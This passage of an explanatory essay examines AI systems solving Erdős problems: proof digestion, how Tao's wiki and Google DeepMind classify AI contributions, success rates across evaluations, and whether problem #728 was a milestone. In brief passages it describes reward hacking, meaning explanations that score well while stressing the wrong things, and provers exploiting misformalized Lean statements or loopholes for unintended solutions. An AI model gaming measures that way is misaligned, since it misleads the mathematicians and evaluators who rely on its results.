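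One reason to want more than this appears in an exchange from the Lean users' chat, two months before the thread, about how to treat machine-generated mathematical text (Chow and Tao, 2025). Timothy Chow argued that if people have properly vetted an argument, its origin should not matter. Tao answered that when people find a proof in the traditional way, they produce more than the final text. Chow is right about correctness, but someone who has spent weeks on a problem usually also knows which approaches fail and which step is the hard one, and vetting a finished text need not teach anyone either of these.

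AI tools that let an expert request a shorter write-up also make it easy for other people to produce long papers that they cannot judge, a problem Tao does not discuss in his thread. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages, after asking AI to find a proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

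Van Doorn, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine that when he gets an idea from a language model, he tries to understand, simplify and generalize it, and that his resulting proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. OpenAI also provided a more readable version of its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. It released the proof under the name "OpenAI", with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the result and presented a streamlined human version. The AI supplied the original and people wrote the more readable companion, which is nearly the reverse of what Tao had imagined in January.

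### Generating, verifying and digesting proofs

By the spring, Tao was describing the problem more broadly. After the solution of #1196, he wrote on Mastodon that mathematics was moving "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance", and that its infrastructure and culture had not adapted. He saw an early sign of this in First Proof, a challenge to solve a set of mathematical problems, which drew more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check or absorb.

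Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at a Stanford conference whose transcript appeared in May 2026, divides the solution of a problem into three stages:

- **Generation** means finding a complete proof.
- **Verification** means making sure that it has no errors.
- **Digestion** means understanding its main ideas, how they connect with earlier work, how one might have thought of them and what further questions they help to answer.

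Until about a year earlier, Tao says, all three stages were hard and people did most of the work in each. Someone who spent months finding a proof usually digested much of it in the process, so nobody needed to treat digestion as a separate task. AI has since made the first two stages much faster, while the third, digestion, "has not budged". Tao calls the result "proof indigestion". He judges whether people have digested a proof by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions.

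This is compatible with his enthusiasm in January. Even if AI can rewrite a proof for any reader in minutes, the new explanation helps only if somebody studies it, and people cannot study faster just because there is more to read. But Tao had also become less hopeful about the explanations themselves. He said in the keynote that asking another AI to improve the exposition of a proof "helps a little".

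Tao's example was the solution to #1196. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a classical estimate about prime numbers. A human author would cite the theorem, but the AI text states and proves it without naming it. A reader could therefore mistake a standard result for a central part of the new argument. Every line of such a text can be correct, so a Lean check would not reveal this problem.

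An audience member asked whether developers could use human feedback to train AI to digest proofs, and Tao's short answer was no. He expected reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure of success without achieving the intended goal. It might produce papers that appear to explain a proof but emphasize the wrong things. He added that digestion takes time and that mathematicians sometimes recognize a paper's importance only years later, so there may be nothing suitable to measure when the paper appears.

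Tao also thinks that mathematicians have too little reason to do this work. Most of the credit goes to whoever proves a result first. Someone who cleans up and explains an existing AI-generated proof gets much less, so fewer people volunteer. He imagined a million lines of disorganized Lean code proving the classification of finite simple groups, whose existing proof is one of the longest in mathematics. Readers would learn only that the theorem is true. Such a file would be better than nothing, but it could discourage people from writing a well-organized version.

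The Erdős Problems website already had too few people to assess claimed solutions. In the spring, nearly twenty were waiting, up from one or two at a time previously. Tao read out a typical message, whose author said that a draft had passed several AI checks but that he had no time to verify every detail, and asked others to do so. Tao said that requiring a Lean proof with each submission would filter out the wrong ones, but would leave people with a flood of correct proofs that nobody had digested.

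An audience member objected that this is not new. Endre Szemerédi's theorem about evenly spaced numbers, for example, first had a complicated and opaque proof, and mathematicians later celebrated clearer ones. Tao agreed that people have always digested proofs in this way, and that an incomprehensible AI proof may also inspire better ones. But he worried that there could be too many proofs to digest. In the past, roughly as much effort was available for digesting proofs as for finding them, and this balance fails if AI finds ten or a hundred times as many.

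Problem #728 passes Tao's test easily. By the end of January, Sothanaphan, Tao and Pomerance could each have given the talk. But the proof was only a few pages long and used standard tools, and it attracted several experts at a time when such solutions were still rare.

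## How Tao's wiki sorts AI contributions

When people quoted his thread out of context, Tao referred readers to the caveats on "AI contributions to Erdős problems", a wiki page under his account on the code-sharing site GitHub that several people can edit. Feng and colleagues write that Tao created the page after OpenAI's October 2025 announcement had drawn attention to Bloom's database.

In the second week of January 2026, when its latest entry was dated 8 January, the page had nine lists:

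| List | What belongs in it | Entry for #728 |
|---|---|---|
| AI results on open problems | AI attempts at problems with no known solution | Full solution, "using arguments similar to" Pomerance's |
| AI solutions later found in the literature | AI proofs of results that turned out to be in print | None |
| AI applied to solved problems | AI work on problems that people already knew to be solved | None |
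| Human and AI collaboration | Results to which people and AI both contributed | None |
| Literature review | AI searches for earlier solutions | A search that found nothing |
| Formalization | Proofs that AI helped to write in a language such as Lean | None |
| Secondary tool use | AI help with supporting tasks | None |
| Rewriting | Existing arguments that AI helped to rewrite | A rewritten argument |
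| Pending | Claims that still need to be assessed | None |

A coloured mark shows how each attempt turned out. Green means a full result, yellow a partial one and red a failed attempt.

Success means different things on different lists. A successful literature search finds an old solution, as GPT-5's did for #339, while a successful attempt at an open problem produces a new one. A count of all the green marks on the page would therefore combine rediscovered papers with new theorems. The literature search for #728 found no earlier solution, which is a poor result for a search but made it more likely that the later proof was new.

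### Why the lists do not form a ranking

The wiki's nine lists are sorted by several different criteria, so their order is not a ranking from most to least original. Some headings depend on whether a solution was already in print, and others on how much people contributed. "Literature review", "formalization" and "rewriting" are kinds of task, and "pending" describes only how far the checking has got.

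A result can fit more than one heading. For example, #1026 counts as a collaboration because people and AI solved it together, but the solution also turned out to be redundant with earlier literature.

The three entries for #728 cover different work. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the solution, an AI literature review had looked for an earlier solution in December, and forum members later used AI to rewrite the argument. Counting entries would therefore count one theorem as three AI contributions.

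Problem #728 is missing from the formalization list, presumably because the Lean work was part of the solution itself, which Aristotle wrote in Lean. It is also missing from the collaboration list, although people had to work out what the question was. The page thus measures the human share by who supplied the proof, which is also how Feng and colleagues use the word "autonomous".

In mid-January, Tao wrote that he saw a tradeoff across the lists between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel the solution was. The completely autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. The wiki lists the AI results on open problems first, but by Tao's account they tend to be easier mathematics than the results that people and AI reached together, which is evidence against reading the order as a ranking.

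### The only full solution

The list of AI results on open problems had 13 entries, and only #728 was a full solution. A partial result can fall far short of a solution. For example, Aristotle proved the easier version of #124 but did not address the harder one.

The list is good evidence that #728 was unusual when Tao wrote his thread. He and the other contributors had been recording AI attempts, including unsuccessful ones, and had listed no other full solution that still appeared new. One in 13 isn't a success rate, though, because people don't report most of their failures.

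The list later gained more solutions. Feng and colleagues had counted eight autonomous solutions by the end of January, though three of them, #728, #729 and #401, share much the same argument.

### What happens when an older paper turns up

If someone finds an earlier solution to a problem in the list of AI results on open problems, the entry belongs instead in the list of AI solutions later found in the literature. The proof is still correct, and only people's knowledge of the literature has changed.

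An apparently new result permanently loses that status once someone finds an earlier paper containing it. The list of such results is therefore always provisional, and its most recent entries are the least tested because people have had the least time to recognise them. This makes comparisons between months misleading, since the latest month will tend to look more original than it was.

Sorting the contributions also requires deciding how close an older paper must come to a solution to count as one. Answering #281 requires combining two old theorems, and answering #728 requires adding one short lemma to Pomerance's 2015 estimates. A strict editor might have thought that lemma too small a difference to matter.

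The entry for #728 handles this reasonably well. It keeps the problem among the new results, since no earlier paper is known to contain the theorem. The same line mentions the similarity to Pomerance's work, which readers will miss if they look only at the green mark.

### The six disclaimers

The page also has six disclaimers, each of which guards against a different mistake.

The Decoder quotes Tao's warning that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". A simple count of solved problems is therefore misleading, because it gives #728 and the unit distance problem equal weight.

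According to the disclaimers on Tao's wiki, the website's label "open" does not prove that a solution is new, because the literature review may be incomplete. Failures also tend to go unreported, so the page cannot show how often AI succeeds. When Erdős or the website stated a question badly, exploiting a loophole, such as the choice a = n in #728, should not earn credit.

The remaining two, on missing context and on formal statements, need more explanation.

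#### Missing context around AI proofs

A mathematician who publishes a proof normally explains where the question came from, what others had done, which steps are standard and what the method might be useful for. Readers rely on this context to judge the result. An AI system may supply a correct proof with little of this context.

Readers may mistake the missing information for evidence. If a careful human author cites no earlier work for a method, a reader can reasonably guess that the author knows of none. The same omission in an AI proof is much weaker evidence, as the link between #728 and Pomerance's work showed.

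Feng and colleagues give a clear example in their treatment of #935. The powerful part of a whole number is what remains after dropping every prime that divides it only once. For instance, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72. One of the three questions in #935 is, in its simplest case, whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can be more than any given multiple of n².

Aletheia proved that the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2), meaning the factor made up of primes that occur more than once, can be arbitrarily many times larger than n². It used solutions of the Pell equation x² − 8y² = 1. If n = 8y², then n + 1 = x², and neither number has a prime factor that occurs only once. The first two such pairs are 8 and 9, and 288 and 289. The powerful part of the product is therefore at least n(n + 1), which exceeds n². Aletheia then showed that, for such n, n + 2 can be divisible by the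 square of an arbitrarily large prime.

This construction looks ingenious to anyone seeing it for the first time, but Feng and colleagues say that experts know it well and that it is "at the level of a graduate student exercise". Their remark doesn't affect the proof's correctness, but it changes what one should conclude about the system that found it.

AI can also supply wrong context. Problem #652 concerns the number of different distances from each of a set of points to the others. Aletheia solved it using a theorem about how often points can lie on curves, and attributed the theorem to a 1992 paper by János Pach and Micha Sharir. The team could not find such a result. A 1998 paper by Pach and Sharir contains a similar theorem with different exponents, and Aletheia's argument works once its exponents are corrected.

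The disclaimer matters even when nobody doubts the proof, because a green mark means only that the problem was solved, and a good research paper does more than solve a problem.

#### Misformalized statements

A formal statement is misformalized if it differs in meaning from the question it is supposed to express. Small conventions can cause this. In Lean's arithmetic for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Suppose someone formalizing a question like #728 wrote the gap as a + b − n but forgot to require that a + b be greater than n. Lean would treat the gap as 0 whenever a + b is less than n, and a prover could use those cases to get an easy, unintended solution.

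Other errors make a statement vacuous, meaning that no object satisfies all its conditions, so any conclusion follows. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true because no such numbers exist.

These errors are common enough to worry about. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics that Tao co-wrote, describes an audit of five collections of Lean problems and their offshoots. The audit flagged 4,833 possible faults and mechanically confirmed 398 of them, including vacuous theorems and statements with counterexamples. Even 398 is high for collections that researchers use to measure AI systems.

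*AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), an anonymous slide deck, lists #728 under misformalization, along with #125 and #741, because people had to clarify the meaning first. For #728, this conflates a bad translation into Lean with a flaw in the original question. The website's English wording was already vague, so a perfect translation would not have helped. Someone who knows Lean can correct a bad translation, but correcting the original question requires judging what Erdős meant.

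### Google DeepMind's four classes

Feng and colleagues sorted Aletheia's results into only four classes. In the first version of their case study, from January 2026, the classes were as follows:

| Class | Meaning | Problems | Nearest list on the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first known correct solution | #652, #1051 | AI results on open problems, full |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia was first to answer one part of a problem | #654, #935, #1040 | AI results on open problems, partial |
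| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia found a correct solution, and people then found another in print | #397, #659, #1089 | AI solutions later found in the literature |
| Literature identification | Aletheia found that a published solution already existed | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 | Literature review |

This classification comes closer than the wiki's to a single scale of novelty. One system did all the work, so the classes do not have to separate AI results from collaborations, and they leave out formalization and rewriting. This makes them easier to compare, but they could not describe everything people did with AI on Bloom's website.

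Whether a result is a rediscovery or a literature identification depends on what the system did, not on the problem. For #333, Aletheia's result was a literature identification because it found the published solution, while the proof Barreto got from GPT-5.2 Pro was at best a rediscovery.

"Partial" also has a narrower meaning here than on the wiki. It refers to problems with several parts, while a yellow mark on the wiki can also cover a weaker version of a single question, such as a proof of #728 for small constants only.

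Even this narrower meaning requires judgement about what Erdős intended. Problem #654 asks whether, among n points in a plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed the points on two perpendicular lines so that every point has fewer than three-quarters of n different distances. This fully answers the question as worded on the website. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which the example violates, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong. The team therefore counted the result as partial.

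The label "autonomous resolution" is generous in other cases. The definition requires a solution found "in a mathematically substantive way", yet Feng and colleagues say that #652 follows immediately from existing results. They also keep the label for #281, which under the wiki's headings belongs with the solutions later found in the literature. The classifications of #281 differ because the wiki gives priority to whether the result was known, while Feng and colleagues seem to have given weight to the AI's different argument.

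The classes are as unstable as the wiki's lists. The first version of the case study reported five new solutions, including the three partial ones, and eight problems with earlier solutions. The team later changed these totals to four and nine, the figures that Quanta Magazine gives. Jiang and colleagues still used five and eight in a survey that covers work up to October 2026. Both pairs add up to 13, so a reader who saw them separately could easily miss that one result was no longer counted as new.

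### How the wiki changed

By June 2026, contributors had reorganised the page. *AI and Math State of the Art* describes a division between primary roles, in which AI did at least part of the mathematics, and secondary ones, such as literature search and formalization. Separate labels showed whether a result was a full solution, a candidate solution, a partial result, an incorrect proof or an argument with major gaps. The page also stated that it was not a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems).

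Jiang and colleagues counted the entries in the last data, from 30 June:

| Category | Human involvement | Comparable literature | Different problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | None identified | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Identified afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
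| Human–AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | – | – | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | – | – | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | – | – | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | – | – | 3 | 3 |

The new arrangement separates some of what the nine lists had mixed. The three categories with little human involvement now differ only in their relation to the literature. Status has its own label, so an unassessed claim no longer needs a "pending" list and can be grouped with other work of its type.

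Collaborations still share a single category whether or not the result was already in print, so the problem with #1026 remains. "Significant" human involvement is also a matter of opinion, and Jiang and colleagues set no threshold of their own for it.

The word "comparable" is also hard to apply. If it refers to the theorem, #728 is a standalone result, because nobody has found an earlier paper that contains it. If it refers to the method, Pomerance's paper, which was identified afterwards, counts as comparable literature, and #728 belongs under "AI alongside literature". Either choice is defensible, so it helps to read the comment beside an entry as well as its category.

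The growth since January is considerable, but the entries for the 57 standalone problems include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so 57 is not the number of problems AI has solved alone. In January, 12 of the 13 entries were likewise less than full solutions. The problem counts cannot be added across categories because the same problem can appear in several.

Formalization accounts for 185 of the 538 entries on the page, or about a third. Among the 256 entries in which AI did some of the mathematics, people had a significant part in 132, slightly more than half. Most entries therefore describe something other than an AI system solving a problem alone. These counts reflect what contributors chose to record, and Jiang and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of how common or successful each kind of work is.

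In the same survey, they argue that a single label such as "solved", "verified" or "autonomous" leaves out too much. They propose recording six things separately: whether the formal or practical task matches the intended problem, exactly what a person or program checked, how the system worked and what it cost, which files are available, what people contributed, and whether experts consider the result original and important. This would avoid forcing #728 into one category, but it would also give the volunteers who keep the records much more work per entry than adding a coloured mark.

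### Who maintains it now

Nobody appears to be maintaining the page. When Jiang and colleagues consulted it on 4 September 2026, it carried a notice that it was no longer updated. They credit it to the "Erdős Problems Community", although it began as Tao's project. Quanta Magazine had reported in August that Tao had stepped away from that community to concentrate on his work.

Bloom's database still records which problems are solved and, increasingly, which solutions have a Lean proof. According to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, 313 of the 576 resolved problems (54 per cent) had one on 17 October 2026, up from 0.9 per cent when the tracker's data began in September 2025. The tracker follows changes in the database, but its dates do not show whether AI helped with a solution. Between the start of July and 17 October, the database changed the status of existing problems to "resolved" 31 times,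 and the wiki has no data from that period on what AI contributed.

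## What one success says about AI's success rate

The solution to problem #728 shows that AI could solve an open Erdős problem with little help, but not how often it can. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because people report what AI solved but not everything it attempted. Barreto and Price were giving models Erdős problems in batches, and others were trying the same thing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can expect a complete count of attempts, since anyone can try.

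If people try AI on 700 problems and it has a 1 in 100 chance of solving each, at least one success is almost certain. Even if the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the odds of at least one success are about even. The first success could therefore have come from tools that fail on nearly every problem.

### The trade-off between autonomy and difficulty

In his mid-January post on the trade-off between AI's share of a solution and the solution's difficulty or novelty, Tao described four kinds of case:

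- AI finds a short solution by itself, mostly with a standard technique. In many of these cases, people then found a very similar result in the literature.
- AI modifies an existing solution, which may itself have come from a person or from AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one or improve the numerical constants.
- People and AI work together at length and reach moderately complicated, new results.
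- People write a difficult research paper mostly by traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks.

The solution to #728 is mainly of the first kind, but also partly of the second, since GPT-5.2 Pro improved its partial result after Barreto's prompt on 5 January. The solutions to #729 and #401 reuse the same argument and are closer to the second kind.

The Decoder reports that Tao, in a follow-up post, attributed the trade-off partly to selection. People can run an autonomous AI system on hundreds of problems at little extra cost per problem. This suits the many obscure problems that few people have seriously tried. These often have straightforward solutions, and a sweep will naturally solve the easiest ones.

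Selection probably also affects which problems people work on with AI. If AI can solve a problem alone, nobody needs to spend weeks helping it, so the problems left for collaborations are harder to begin with. The trade-off is therefore weak evidence about what human help adds. Measuring that would require giving the same problems to AI alone and to people working with AI.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao compared the problems to a mountain range in the dark, with walls three feet high, walls fifteen feet high and cliffs a mile high. He likened AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human. They jump around at random and reach the tops of the lowest walls, but they cannot climb partway up a higher one, hold on and continue from there.

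In January, Tao also estimated that AI tools could solve only about one to two per cent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. Bloom's site then had 696 problems not marked as solved, so his estimate comes to about 7 to 14 problems.

### Google DeepMind's count of its failures

A few groups have counted their failures. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 or so problems that Bloom's site then labelled open. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues gave prominence to the full figures:

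| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed answers | 137 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The success rate depends on which answers are counted. Of the 700 problems, 63 (9 per cent) received technically correct answers, but only 13 (1.9 per cent) received correct answers to the intended question. Most of those 13 solutions were already in print. Only two, for #652 and #1051, were apparently new solutions to a whole problem, or 0.3 per cent of the 700. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because it mixes new solutions with literature searches and because a problem the website labels "open" may already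 have been solved.

Aletheia might have done better in a different setup. Its checker may have rejected some correct answers, and the team did not have time to go through everything it produced. The team also had not told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses. Feng and colleagues say this omission caused most of the cases where a correct answer missed the intended question, since some technical terms have more than one valid meaning.

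Problem #728 was still open in December, so it must have been one of the 700, but it is not among the 13 that Aletheia answered as intended. Neither are #729, #401 and #281, yet GPT-5.2 Pro produced solutions to all four in January. One system's failure to solve a problem in one sweep therefore does not show that no AI of the time could solve it, and the share of problems that some AI system can solve may be well above the share solved in any single run.

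The failures also took up people's time. The team had to grade 200 answers to find 13 useful ones, or about 15 for each. Feng and colleagues point out that people who say AI is accelerating science often count the cases where it saved time but not the hours others spend checking wrong answers and looking for earlier solutions.

### Two more counts

In January, the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a public database of attempts, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder reported success rates of one to two per cent in the database, with the successes mostly on easier problems.

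The database is useful because it includes failed attempts. Its labels distinguish, for example, an "accepted" proof from a "known" result and from a "technicality", which answers the problem as stated but not as intended. However, "solved" on the site means only that a model claimed to have solved the problem. Anyone may contribute attempts, so contributors still influence which problems and outcomes the database contains.

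In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that another agent, which writes its proofs in Lean, had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, or about 2.5 per cent. The 353 were all the Erdős statements then in Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, they included separate parts of the same problem and stronger and weaker variants.

The nine successes came from seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider four unambiguously resolved. For #741, the agent disproved the statement under one reading of "density", proved it under another and left a third open. It settled two of the three parts of #12 and only a variant of #138. Dividing four by 353 would not give a better rate, because the 353 are individual statements rather than whole problems.

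### What was missing from the evidence

In August 2026, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, wrote that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities had not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes and not failures, and some have non-scientific incentives. They often leave out:

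- the number of attempts
- the amount of human "scaffolding", meaning the guidance and set-up that people provide
- the computing power they used
- the degree of "contamination", meaning how much of the solution was already in the literature

He added that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be true.

Tao also wrote a template for such claims: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Until someone fills in each "some", two people can argue about AI's success rate while meaning different things. The record for #728 covers the tools, the supervision and the earlier literature fairly well, but lacks the number of attempts and the cost.

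Later announcements also left out the number of failed attempts. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its model Astra and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), an AI blogger, wrote that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

Knowing which problems to try also matters. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that two models already available to the public had since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions. Those models may have had the ability all along, but nobody could have known in advance which of many open problems to give them.

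### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, the test he designed with Bloom to address most of the shortcomings on Tao's list. The test sets its problems in advance and reports every result, including failures. Besides the $300 budget per problem, each model gets only one attempt and 72 hours of working time, with no internet access.

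Looking for the hardest and most interesting of the 652 problems then open, Bloom chose 68 formal statements covering 65 numbered problems. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had produced it, would be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal. Problem #728 would hardly have qualified. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems that met this standard before the test began.

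At launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. It disproved #74, about infinite graphs, for $218 and proved #126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, all scored 0 per cent. Astra also disproved #1, which dates from 1931 and may have been the oldest open Erdős problem, but this cost $405 and did not count.

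A model that scores zero may still have some chance of solving each problem. With a 3 per cent chance on each of 68 problems, a model would fail on all of them about one time in eight. The difference between Astra and the others is probably real, though. Astra solved #74 and #126 every time Epoch AI reran them, so a model of similar ability would very likely have solved at least one of the two.

The test may also underestimate what the models can do, because they have to find each proof and also write it in Lean. The ordinary proof that settled the unit distance problem in May was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result not yet in Lean's library. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

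### A share of problems or a chance per attempt

Tao's January estimate of one to two per cent was for the share of open problems that AI could solve. The database instead measures the share of attempts that succeed. Tao also used this second measure in the interview with Patel, where he said that systematic studies found that a tool had a success rate of "maybe 1% or 2%" on any given problem. He added that companies can "buy scale" and that "you just pick the winners".

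If AI can reliably solve 2 per cent of the problems and none of the rest, repeated attempts won't solve any more. But if it has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts would solve a given problem with a probability of 87 per cent, and anyone who could pay for that many attempts on every problem could solve most of them.

Epoch AI's repeated attempts help to distinguish these possibilities. Outside the official test, it gave Astra more tries at the same problems, often with larger budgets. Counting all attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom report these results:

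| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, each tried two to five times | 0 of 172 |

Across all these attempts, Astra succeeded about 7 per cent of the time. If its chance had been the same on every problem, the odds of solving #74 six times out of six would have been about one in seven million. Its chance of success therefore clearly varied by problem. Astra could solve a few reliably but made no visible progress on most. For some in between, such as #548 and #571, another attempt or a larger budget can help.

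Repeated attempts are expensive. The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, at about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, at more than $44,000 each. That may still be cheap for problems of this importance, but the cost of a single successful run, such as the $363 run that solved #548, is misleading.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

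AI systems have had much higher success rates on other tests. First Proof, the challenge Tao mentioned in the spring, uses research problems that mathematicians have already solved but never posted online. In its second batch, the organizers gave ten problems to four AI systems, and expert referees judged the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Tao reports that for seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

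The First Proof contributors already had short proofs of their problems. An open problem may have only a very long proof, or none that anyone could find with current methods. First Proof also counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems succeeds, whereas FrontierMath Erdős scores each model separately.

OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried for its largest release of results, in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them (9 per cent). OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which would make the rate for full solutions about 6 per cent. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original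 problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. The average result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the results.

| Test | What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | An answer to the intended question, even if already in print | 700 problems labelled open | 1.9% |
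| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January 2026 | A successful attempt | Attempts that people submitted | 1–2% |
| Google DeepMind's Lean agent, May 2026 | A Lean proof or disproof | 353 statements, including parts and variants | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch | A passing grade for at least one of four systems | 10 problems with known short proofs | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 | 68 hard open problems | 3% |
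| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | A full or partial result, by OpenAI's count | About 4,000 open problems | 9% |

Several of these rates are close together even though AI improved greatly between December 2025 and September 2026, because the later problems were much harder. Most of Aletheia's 13 successes were solutions that had already been published, and Feng and colleagues thought that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions it solved. Astra's two successes were new solutions to problems that Bloom had picked for their difficulty.

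It is also possible to underestimate AI's success rate. By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, or a quarter. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it doesn't measure the success rate of any one model. Still, Bloom chose the 68 problems before any were solved, so the 17 were not picked afterwards for being easy.

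### What this means for Tao's January estimate

Tao's estimate of one to two per cent applied to the tools of January 2026, so the results from the autumn do not contradict it. Feng and colleagues had counted eight autonomous solutions by the end of January, or about 1.1 per cent of the 700 problems. This agrees with Tao's figure but is not independent support for it, because he already knew of several of the eight when he made the estimate.

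Later results are better evidence. If AI could easily solve only 7 to 14 of the problems, new solutions should soon have stopped. Tao told Patel that the purely AI solutions had come within about a month and then stopped, "not for lack of trying". He knew of three attempts to run the best models on every open problem. These had produced minor observations and found some earlier solutions in the literature, but had yielded no new solution by AI alone.

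Tao said in the same interview that people had by then solved about fifty Erdős problems with AI assistance, or roughly 7 per cent of those open in January. If most of these had needed only minimal human help, his estimate was too low. He did not say how many had, but he thought almost all of the fifty had basically no earlier literature.

The estimate was probably about right for January, but it soon went out of date. Astra's 3 per cent cannot replace it, because Bloom deliberately chose hard problems. Astra might do better on the other open problems, but many of the easy ones had already been solved, and those that remained were still unsolved after several sweeps by earlier models. Tao had told Patel that after the next big advance in the models, people would try again and "a few more will be breached".

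## Whether the result was a milestone

"Milestone" can mean the first result of its kind, an important result, or a sign of what comes next. These are separate claims, since an easy theorem can be the first of its kind and an important one may lead to nothing further.

Tao used the word "milestone" mainly in the first sense. His sentence combines autonomy, an answer to the intended question and the lack of a known earlier solution. As far as the public knew, no earlier AI result had met all three conditions. Tao did not claim that the theorem was important. He took the result as a sign that the tools had improved "in recent months", but did not predict what they would prove next.

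The Decoder opened by reporting that Tao had documented "a milestone in applying AI to math problems", though Tao had written only about Erdős problems. The article then called the solution "a significant step", which moves from the first meaning towards the second. It also passed on Tao's warning not to read too much into the result, but readers who see a famous mathematician quoted on a "milestone" will probably still assume that he thinks the mathematics matters.

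### Rival firsts

Several earlier AI results could compete for the title of first:

| Earlier result | Date | How it differs from #728 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's constructions | 2025 | Improved known bounds without settling the problems |
| #848, by Sawhney and Sellke with GPT-5 | 2025 | People supplied much of the proof |
| #124, by Aristotle | November 2025 | Answered only the easier version |
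| #1051, by Aletheia | December 2025 | Google DeepMind had not yet published it |
| #333, by GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Erdős had resolved it in 1977 |

AlphaEvolve had worked on at least one of Erdős's questions, the minimum overlap problem, and found a construction that very slightly improved the best known bound. A better construction narrows the range of possible answers, but the exact answer remains unknown.

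Aristotle was first, by about five weeks, only if it is enough to correctly answer the question as printed rather than as intended.

Aletheia's solution to #1051 has the strongest claim to being a milestone. It came about a month before the proof of #728 and needed no second prompt. Feng and colleagues could see no particular human argument behind it, although it uses a classical idea. The proof of #728, by contrast, closely follows Pomerance. #1051 is therefore the better example of autonomy and originality of method, but the team's paper did not appear until the end of January.

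Feng and colleagues do not claim to have been first. They call #1051 "an early example" of AI autonomously resolving a slightly non-trivial Erdős problem, and write that they are "content to cede priority" on #397, which other people announced first. Problem #728 was the first by the usual convention that credit goes to whoever makes a result public, but not by date of discovery. Tao's hedge about existing literature does not cover the earlier discovery, because an unpublished company result is not in the literature.

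The conditions that made #728 the first of its kind were not arbitrary, although almost anything is a first if one adds enough conditions. People had learned from cases like #124 to ask whether a solution answered the intended question, and from #333 and OpenAI's October announcement to ask whether the problem had already been solved. A result that passed all these tests was news to anyone who had followed the false alarms, even if the problem was minor.

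### How important the theorem was

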